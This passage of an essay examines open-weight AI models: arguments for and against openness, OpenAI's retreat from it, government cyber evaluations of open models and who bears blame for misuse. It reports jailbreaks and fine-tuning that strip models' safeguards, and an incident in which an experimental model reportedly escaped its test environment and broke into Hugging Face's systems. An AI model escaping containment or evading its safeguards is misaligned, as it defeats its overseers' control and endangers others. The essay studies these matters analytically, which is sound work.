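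The comparison is therefore poor for AI as a whole but reasonable for particular capabilities. Amodei drew a similar line when he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The practical problem for developers is finding out which capabilities a model has before they publish it.

### Good users and bad users

Hibbard argued that benign and competent people would have to outcompete malicious users, and that "good guy" AIs would stop the bad ones. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2015 interview that Alexander quoted. He said that most humans are good, so if many people have AI, their systems together can contain the occasional bad actor. He thought a single AI far more powerful than anything else would be worse, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

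Goertzel and Pitt also observed that knowledge about many very dangerous technologies is already public, but terrorist groups make little use of it. They thought the reason was mainly social, because people who join such groups can seldom turn published research into working systems. They admitted that nobody could estimate how far this protection extends.

If most terrorists are held back by a lack of skill, an AI model that can explain each step and correct mistakes would supply part of what they lack. It also matters less that attackers are outnumbered when attack is much easier than defence. Bostrom imagined a future in which anyone can cheaply engineer a microorganism that devastates the environment, while protection against it remains far too expensive. If enough independent groups were able to make it, someone eventually would, through malice, blackmail or accident.

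The balance between attack and defence varies by field. In cybersecurity, a company can use the same model as its attackers to find and fix weaknesses in its own software first, which is why the signatories of the July letter wanted defenders to have models of comparable ability. Amodei gave biology as a counterexample, worrying that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid vaccine development. Defenders also have to get a vaccine to hundreds of millions of people, even though an attacker may need to succeed only once.

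The idea that good AIs will restrain bad ones has further weaknesses. Bostrom noted that having many AIs does not guarantee that any of them will act in humans' interests. Competition among many modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. Open development may also lead different groups to build on the same code, giving all their AIs the same flaw. The systems meant to contain a failure might then fail in the same way.

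### The race between developers

Bostrom's most important argument against openness concerns the last stage before someone builds a superhuman AI. It can be set out in four steps:

1. If developers share their algorithms and code, differences in ability between them shrink, because only computing power and data still separate them.
2. When rivals are close behind, a leader who pauses or accepts a weaker system loses the lead.
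3. Making an AI safe may require a pause, or may make it weaker.
4. Openness therefore makes it harder for the leader to make its AI safe, and the more rivals there are, the likelier it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

He gave the example of safety work that takes six months and can start only when the rest of the system is complete. A developer with a one-year lead could do this work and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead could not. In another example, the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A developer far ahead of its rivals might accept that for a while and use the time to find a better method or negotiate an agreement with them.

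In Alexander's more dramatic version, Dr. Good works out the principles of AI, publishes them and begins testing, and Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and switches the machine on. Another blog post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, applied the argument to OpenAI, saying that its founding had given Google's DeepMind a credible competitor and that sharing its results was helping to create more competitors, some perhaps less committed to safety.

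Hibbard replied in 2016 that a hard takeoff is unlikely. The first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and an AI has to learn from the world, which takes time. He argued that governments could therefore detect and stop a secret project, provided the public demanded transparency. He was right that training leading models is expensive, but someone who downloads finished weights avoids that expense, and a model that runs on 64 chips is much easier to hide than the data centre that trained it.

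A better reply, from Bostrom himself, is that developers have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed if they believe they will share in the benefits of AI whoever builds it first. Openness today could help build that trust. The argument against openness also assumes that a leader would use its lead to work on safety. If it would use the extra months to get further ahead instead, a closer race would do little to reduce safety.

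Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, which is less than the six months in Bostrom's example. Open weights are only part of the reason the race is so close, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also compete with one another, and none of them could pause for six months without worrying about the other two. Releasing weights also reveals less than releasing the code and science that Bostrom had in mind. A rival can use and adapt the finished model but doesn't learn how to train a better one. Releasing weights without the training recipe probably tightens the race less than full openness would, although it makes misuse just as easy.

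### What to share, and when

Bostrom expected the benefits of openness to exceed the harms in the short run, because it mostly spreads existing techniques and software costs almost nothing to copy. Over a somewhat longer period he was less sure, because companies may invest less in research if they cannot profit from it exclusively. His serious worries were about the long run, but even there, whether openness is bad depends partly on whose interests count. Nearly 1% of the human population dies each year, so people alive today have a strong interest in getting advanced AI soon. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would care much more about reducing the risk of extinction.

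He also argued that the answer depends on what a developer is being open about:

| What the developer shares | Main benefit | Main cost | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Faster progress, and outsiders can contribute | A closer race as advanced AI approaches | Good in the near term, potentially dangerous later |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Other developers can use them | May reveal other technical secrets | Clearly good if little else leaks |
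| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | May intensify the race | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Builds trust and attracts support to projects with widely shared aims | Little, in his account | Generally good |

The table shows why "open or closed" is too crude a choice. One company could keep its weights private but publish its safety research, its plans and its test results, while another could publish its weights and almost nothing else.

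Bostrom considered a policy of sharing science and code openly at first and closing later. Early discoveries will probably have spread widely by the time advanced AI arrives, so publishing them may do little to make the final race closer. But one of the main reasons to favour openness is to assure other people that no small group will keep the benefits for itself, and a developer that can close whenever it likes doesn't give that assurance.

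### How OpenAI stopped being open

OpenAI took roughly this course. OpenAI (2015) said it would be a non-profit that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, share any patents with the world and collaborate freely. Altman went further in the interview that Alexander quoted and said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

In private the founders were more cautious. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a June 2015 message in which Altman told Elon Musk, his future co-chair, that they would keep discussing what to open-source and what not to. In November Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

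On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous", and sent him a link to Alexander's post. OpenAI hid Hassabis's name when it published the exchange, but a trial exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) shows it. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the post's argument accurately and replied that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the technology came closer. He took the company's name to mean that everyone should share in the benefits of AI once it was built, and thought OpenAI did not have to publish the science. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

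The remark about recruitment fits other events at the time. DeepMind was reportedly preparing large counteroffers to OpenAI's first employees, and Musk had written before the launch that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. Bostrom observed that AI researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so an employer may choose openness for reasons unrelated to altruism.

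OpenAI was partly open about this reservation. In March 2016, co-founder Greg Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*, saying that giving research away was best in the short term but that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Still, a reader of the founding announcement would not have guessed that OpenAI expected to become less open as it approached its goal.

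The clearest break with openness came with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training data from its technical report, citing both competition and safety (Fortune, 2023). Sutskever told a journalist that the secrecy was primarily about competitors, and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable (Kahn, 2023, *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*). In another interview that month, he said of the company's earlier openness: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong" (quoted in Boucher, *Incoming hot take on this Verge article about someone from OpenAI*). He expected it to be obvious within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

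The emails show that Sutskever had accepted the safety argument by 2016, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, so the company did not invent it in 2023 to excuse a commercial decision. But by his own account, safety was not the main reason for the secrecy around GPT-4. OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy by then, so an outsider could not tell whether it would have become secretive for safety reasons alone.

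Musk left in 2018 and later sued. OpenAI (2024) published the "Yup" exchange to show that he had known the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. At the 2026 trial, his lawyer argued that OpenAI's founding charter required it to open-source its technology and that its leaders had failed to do so (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). The jury found that Musk had filed too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Because the decision was based on timing, it did not settle whether a developer's early promise of openness can bind it.

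### The letter of July 2026

Two months after the verdict, OpenAI signed a letter defending open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the release of Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open models, and American companies that used or hosted them worried about a ban.

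The letter, dated 24 July, began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) adds OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Musk's company SpaceX. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by 2 August.

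Most of the letter is about economics. Open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices, and they let customers avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They ask the government to expand access to computing power and avoid "premature restrictions". They make no commitments about their own models, so OpenAI and Google could sign without releasing the weights of their strongest ones.

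Anthropic did not sign the letter, but Amodei wrote in his statement on 27 July that he agreed with much of it and that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. He thought this danger did not depend on whether the model was open, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret. His second fear was misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks, along with models that do not behave as intended. He thought open weights could be riskier than closed ones in these cases, partly because nobody can withdraw them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

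Instead, he wanted tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's model), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The two sides therefore agree that a general ban would be a mistake, but they differ about what should happen before a release. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities first, without assuming that openness helps either defenders or attackers. The difference matters most for open weights, because copies are already circulating by the time anyone has demonstrated a serious harm.

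### Commercial interests

Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, PPC Land reported. The company sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open ones. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. The limits he proposes on chips and distillation would also benefit Anthropic commercially by slowing down its Chinese rivals, whether or not they make anyone safer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that Anthropic sells premium models to the US government, and argued that its concern about AI in Chinese hands is more about national policy than safety.

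Amodei does not seem to have changed his mind about restrictions when they threatened somebody else, although The Next Web found Anthropic's position inconsistent. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic objected that other companies' models already had the same capability. The letter's signatories could make the same objection to a ban on open weights, which would take the models away only from people who obey the rules. In his statement, Amodei makes nearly the same point about American businesses.

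The signatories have commercial interests too. Bostrom described how a company can profit from giving something away if it owns a complementary asset that becomes more valuable as a result. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Dell sells the servers, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Replit builds products on other companies' models, so they all gain if good models are cheap and plentiful.

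Commercial interest does not explain every signature. Amazon signed even though, as State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) pointed out, it is Anthropic's largest investor. OpenAI signed too, although it earns its money from closed models that compete with open ones. A company's motives are a reason to ask for evidence, but they do not make its claims false. The central question is whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. The letter offers an analogy with open-source software and Amodei offers a plausible example from biology, but neither gives measurements.

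## How much danger do today's open models add?

Government testers in Britain and the United States have measured part of what open models add to an attacker's abilities. In 2026, they found that the best open models performed about as well in simulated cyberattacks as the best closed models had some months earlier, and that the open models' safeguards rarely interfered. Much less is known about how often people have used open models to hurt others.

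### Marginal risk

A model that explains how to do something dangerous adds little danger if a web search turns up the same explanation. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk of deliberate misuse they add beyond that of closed models or older technology. They set out six steps for estimating it and worked through two examples.

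| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: who would do what? | Hackers, small groups or states search for weaknesses automatically | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw that works | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
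| Existing defences | Companies layer their defences, search for flaws themselves and pay outsiders who report them | Platforms can take down known images, but the software is everywhere |
| Evidence of added risk | The researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model | Open models can depict a specific person and need little skill, and there are real victims |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use models too, and have better access to their own systems | The models run on a phone or laptop, so only the images and specialised versions are practical targets |
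| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep the better tools, and attack does not suddenly gain on defence | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" uses a six-step framework to assess how much risk open models add. It finds the added risk low for attacks that exploit software flaws and considerable for sexual images made without consent. Nobody can recall an open model in either case, so irreversibility alone does not determine how dangerous a release is. The paper also applies the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds the analysis incomplete in six. Those six may still be right about the danger, but they did not show that open models increase it.

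Kapoor and colleagues were clear that the method can't determine whether a developer should release a model. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits, or count what people lose if the model stays private. It also covers only risks that somebody has already thought of.

### A baseline that moves

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers may release any model that adds less than 5% to the existing risk, and that each new model adds 3% to the risk just before its release. Every model passes, but the additions compound, so after ten releases the risk is about 34% higher than at the start (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34). If developers measured from the original level instead, the second release would fail, because the total increase would be about 6.1% (1.03² ≈ 1.061).

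A defender of the marginal test can reply that it fits the decision a developer faces. When the tenth developer decides, nine models are already available, and holding back the tenth avoids only the last 3%. A fixed baseline would also have stopped the second developer partly because of what the first one did. And risk does not have to accumulate this way, because defences improve too, which is why Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to anticipate new ones.

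This reply works well for a single decision, but it is weaker when developers watch each other, because each release then helps the next developer justify its own. Developers could avoid most of this problem by reporting both the increase in danger over the latest models and the increase since a fixed date.

In practice, developers tend to report how much danger a model adds to what is already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam as having a "Limited" effect on biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. For biology, the developer compared Beam with twelve open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. OpenAI made a similar comparison before it released gpt-oss. If Beam does no better than the twelve, releasing it adds little danger, but the models people can already download may be dangerous.

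Moonshot's limit is looser still. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, the limit rises whenever Anthropic or OpenAI trains a model that is better at hacking, even if only a few trusted customers can use it.

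### How far open models trail in cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. In July 2026, it published its first analysis of the gap between open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The analysis compares two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

The testers gave each model 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding weaknesses in websites, with five attempts at each task. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight call for an expert with at least ten years of security experience. AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, and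 each model tried it ten times.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months. Its internal tests had shown a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

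Those headline figures make V4-Pro look better than it is. On the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading cyber models, so V4-Pro must have been more than seven months behind the leading models on this test. AISI has only a few simulated attacks, so it treats them as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks. It is also hard to tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill or has lost track of a long job.

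The open models were much cheaper. AISI calculated, from the developers' advertised prices, that an attempt at the simulated attack using 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker on a small budget could therefore make many more attempts with V4-Pro, although each would be weaker. This price advantage is recent. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared models on a broader set of benchmarks and found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

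Safeguards hardly hindered the testing. V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, but never for long enough to matter.

AISI listed several limits to its results. It did not tune the open models for its tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated network has no defenders fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes it easier to attack than a well-protected real one. The results apply only to cyberattacks. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made one of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and the results don't predict whether open models will repeat it.

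AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to fix their systems before similar abilities spread. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed in 2024 that defenders would keep the better tools, and their low risk rating for software flaws depended on that assumption. By mid-2026, some defenders still had better tools, but their lead was only a few months and depended on a closed developer giving them access.

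### Other tests of the same models

CAISI reached a similar result after downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model on par with Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in cyber ability, and with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability. Two government bodies using different tests both found a four-month gap, which is fairly strong evidence, at least for short tasks.

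The model did worse on longer attacks. The security company Irregular also tested it, and *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios. It often managed the early steps but failed to build on them. Irregular placed it in a similar range to closed models from early 2026, but found it less reliable.

Kimi K3 got further a few weeks later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

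The agencies also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known weaknesses in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, significantly below the leading American models, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is being able to run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading models did for about 20 of the 41.

The agencies concluded from this that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They called the assessment preliminary because they could run only a few tests. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the work.

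These comparisons understate what open models offer an attacker. The agencies tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. A criminal with an ordinary OpenAI or Anthropic account can use only what gets past those safeguards, while someone running Kimi K3 at home can use all of its ability.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

By August the gap looked smaller again. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained to find security flaws, scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test that uses known flaws, with 84.5%. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of these skills and gave selected security partners early access. Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

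A high score on CyberGym does not mean a model can discover new flaws at the same rate. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the paper that introduced the benchmark, in which models produced 759 crashes in real software and manual checks of those crashes confirmed nine previously unknown flaws.

Better evidence came in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete attacks on software by itself, as Mythos Preview had done five months before. In their simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past those of Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, so their comparison of safeguards should be treated with some caution. CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight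 model, which is consistent with their view of its abilities.

Moonshot, by contrast, removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own benchmark, while a similar version without this precaution scored 90.5%. Moonshot said K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Training choices can evidently lower the risk of a release, but here they lowered it by less than one generation of progress raised it.

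### What refusals measure

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks that could serve either research or harm. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

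Some of CAISI's results seem to contradict this. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require the same sort of skill but don't state a malicious purpose. The model apparently refuses based on how a request is worded, and attackers have no reason to reveal their purpose.

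Closed models have a similar weakness, except that their filters err towards refusing. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave models two sets of biology tasks, one with concealed dangers and little research value, and one based on legitimate published work that merely sounds risky. Most refusals came from the provider's filters rather than the model, and the filters seemed to react more to biological wording than to actual risk. Opus 4.7's refusals in SaferAI's test therefore show that its provider is cautious, but not that the model can tell a dangerous request from a harmless one.

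*CyberDualEval* (2026) recorded 5,614 refusals for closed models in its cyber tests, and 5,586 of them (99.5%) came from the provider's filters or a switch to another model. If one of those companies published its model's weights, the published model would lack nearly all of that protection. The difference SaferAI found between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7 is therefore largely due to one model being published and the other hosted, and only partly due to Z.ai's training.

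Keeping a model on its developer's servers doesn't guarantee safety. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because xAI and Google host these models, they can at least repair them.

### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is thinner and harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies that found language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They added that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to carry out the work.

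The models in those studies are now far out of date. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That result does not prove that the models would have helped. But open models have since matched the general ability of leading models from late 2025, and they lack the filters that those companies thought necessary.

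CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The benchmark did not measure whether the answers were correct, and a detailed but wrong answer might even slow an attacker down. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 is a few months behind on biology tasks is more worrying, but it only covers tasks done on a computer. A comparison of how novices do real laboratory work with and without an open model would settle the question, but neither test included one.

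The marginal risk in biology could therefore be close to zero or serious. Because a pandemic can kill so many people, this uncertainty is a reason for much more caution than the average estimate alone would suggest. The shifting baseline also matters more in biology than elsewhere, because companies can deal with a series of small increases in the risk of password theft as they occur, but there may be no chance to correct a similar series of increases in the risk of a pandemic.

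### Harm outside the tests

Sexual imagery is still the clearest case of harm from open models. Kapoor and colleagues cited several incidents with real victims, and they warned that AI-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm the police who investigate it. But Bengio and colleagues say that although misuse of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual imagery is well documented, systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited.

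The best-documented cases of AI-assisted cybercrime involve closed models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* summarises an August 2025 report in which Anthropic described crimes committed with Claude. One criminal used it to steal data and extort the owners, letting it choose what to take and how much to demand. North Korean workers used it to get remote jobs at American companies under false pretences. Someone with little technical skill used it to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold the ransomware to others. Terrorist groups have also jailbroken commercial chatbots to plan attacks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

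The record of known cases is bound to contain more closed models than open ones, whichever criminals prefer, so we can't conclude from it that closed models cause more crime. Anthropic knew about these cases because the requests went through its computers. If the same criminals had used GLM-5.2 on their own machines, Z.ai would have seen nothing, and investigators might never have learned which model was involved.

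The lack of records doesn't prove hidden harm either. Many criminals may use the strongest model they can get, as the cases involving Claude suggest, and until recently that was nearly always a closed one. As open models catch up and become cheaper, criminals have less reason to risk exposure on a company's servers. Anyone who waits for crime figures before judging the newest models will probably judge them only after they have been public for a year.

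### Help for defenders

The claim that open models help defenders needs evidence too. Its supporters often cite an incident from July 2026. According to preliminary accounts summarised by JP Schnapper-Casteras for the Atlantic Council, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models. Hugging Face tried to use AI to investigate, but hosted models blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own systems.

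The case is good evidence specifically that open models can help people investigate attacks. Investigators have to examine malicious material, and a filter that reacts to wording can easily mistake them for attackers. Hugging Face could not wait for another company to make an exception. Using an open model also let it keep the evidence on its own machines. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that this matters to any organisation whose code and logs can't leave its own systems, but that such an organisation then has to do its own monitoring and set its own limits on what the model may do.

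This single case is weaker evidence for the broader claim that open models make the world safer on balance, and the open model helped to analyse a break-in that had already happened. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Schnapper-Casteras is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The trouble came from a closed developer's model, which counts against the idea that keeping weights private is enough to keep people safe, but we can infer little from this about what criminals will do with open models.

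Defenders might also get much of the same benefit without open release. Through its Glasswing project, Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar, and it says they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That is far more than anyone has credited to an open model, but the count is Anthropic's own, and finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone fixes it. The project also did nothing for organisations that Anthropic didn't select. A better system of emergency access might have served Hugging Face just as well, but none existed at the time.

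*CyberDualEval* comes closest to directly comparing help and harm. The three open-weight models it tested scored highest on both safe utility (61.9% to 68.2%) and threat (59.3% to 63.6%). The same willingness to help seems to produce both results, which makes it difficult to keep one without the other after the weights are public.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because he says hospitals can't change their tactics within a week as ransomware groups can. Delangue is probably right about organisations like his own, which has engineers who could set up a large model in the middle of a crisis. Most hospitals have no such engineers, so they would have nobody to run the model even though publishing the weights makes it available to them as well as to their attackers.

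## Who is responsible for harm done with openly released AI?

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding flaws in software, after training it to refuse criminal requests. A hobbyist who dislikes refusals fine-tunes them away and uploads the altered model to a hosting site. A criminal downloads this version and uses it to lock a hospital's files until the hospital pays. The criminal is to blame, but it is harder to say whether the company is too, since it never met the hobbyist or the criminal and had forbidden what they did.

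Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harm done with open-weight models as an open question in their framework for releasing them. They describe a realistic case in which one skilled team strips a model's safeguards and republishes it, and people with no special skill then run the unsafe version. The person who removes the safeguards and the person who does the harm may never have any contact.

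### Does the criminal's choice clear the developer?

The company's best defence is that somebody else freely decided to attack the hospital. A theory by the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, supports this defence. Every event has countless necessary conditions, but Hart and Honoré thought that we pick out only two kinds as causes: free, informed, voluntary human acts, and freakish coincidences. If a second such act or coincidence comes between the first and the harm, the first counts only as a background condition.

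For example, a man sets a bomb against a prison wall, knowing that the blast will kill a guard. He lights the fuse and leaves, but it goes out. A passing stranger relights it to enjoy the explosion. Under the standard legal rules, the first man did not cause the guard's death.

A later act breaks the chain only if the person who commits it is a responsible adult, is not coerced, and has a motive that the first person did not supply. Usually that person must also intend the harm, though recklessness, but not carelessness, is sometimes enough. The criminal in the hospital case meets these conditions. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own notes and unknowingly damages the safety training does not, because it was careless at worst. On this view, a developer bears more responsibility for accidents caused by well-meaning users than for crimes committed with its model.

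The usual objection is that people can be to blame for knowingly supplying the means. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, gives the example of someone who pays a hitman. Only the hitman is the killer, but the person who paid him still caused the killing through him. Gardner calls the person who commits the wrong the principal, and says that accomplices make their difference to the world through principals. The criminal's free choice therefore shows that the company did not attack the hospital, but the company may still have been an accomplice.

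Criminal courts can be very hard on accomplices. *Against Accomplice Liability* cites one person found guilty of theft for holding a thief's baby while he emptied a cash register, and another found guilty of making bootleg liquor for bringing the maker his lunch. Both knew whom they were helping and with what. A company that publishes a model's weights knows only that some of its many users will be criminals. A shopkeeper who sells crowbars knows the same about his customers, and we don't call him a burglar's accomplice unless the burglar told him what the crowbar was for.

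The comparison with the shopkeeper works less well for more dangerous goods. Someone who sold explosives to masked strangers could not defend himself by saying that he never asked what the explosives were for. The more dangerous the product, the more a supplier should find out about the customers, and a developer that publishes weights has chosen to make this impossible. Not knowing the users is therefore a poor defence when a model might help someone kill thousands of people, although it is a good one for an ordinary model.

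### Cause, foresight, control and alternatives

Even if the company can be an accomplice, it isn't to blame for everything that people do with its model. Four considerations affect how much blame it deserves.

**Causal contribution.** Lawyers usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If the criminal could have used another open model just as well, the company seems not to be liable. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an exception for cases where one sufficient cause takes effect before another. If two people each start a fire that would destroy a house, the one whose fire arrives first is liable, even though the other fire would have destroyed it anyway. The company may be in a similar position, because the criminal used its model even if others were available.

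Gardner discusses a similar excuse, the arms dealer's "If I don't do it, somebody else will." He finds it lame because the dealer has to answer for his own deals. Other dealers' readiness to sell could justify those deals only if he made them to prevent the other sales. By the same reasoning, a developer that believes a release is wrong cannot excuse it by pointing out that rivals have published similar models. Those models are still relevant to whether the release is wrong, since they affect how much danger it adds. Arms dealing is a bad comparison in this respect, because most people who download a model do nothing harmful with it.

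**Foreseeability.** A developer can be almost certain that someone will remove a model's refusals, because people have done so with earlier models. But a person who foresees one danger is not to blame for every other harm. Dropping a can of nitroglycerin is negligent because it might explode. If the can instead cuts a man's toe and he bleeds to death, his death is not the kind of harm that made dropping it negligent. Similarly, a company that ignored warnings about its model's hacking skills is responsible if someone uses the model to hack a hospital, but those warnings do not make it responsible for harm to a user who trusted the model's bad medical advice.

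The standard for blame has to include what a reasonable developer would have found out, as well as what the company actually foresaw. Otherwise, a company could avoid blame by not testing its models.

**Control.** The company could not stop the attack once the weights were public. This excuses it for not repairing the hobbyist's copy, but it does not excuse the release, because the company gave up control knowingly. A driver who jumps out of a moving car can't plead that he wasn't at the wheel when it hit someone. We should ask what the company did while it still had control. Removing hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, counts in a developer's favour.

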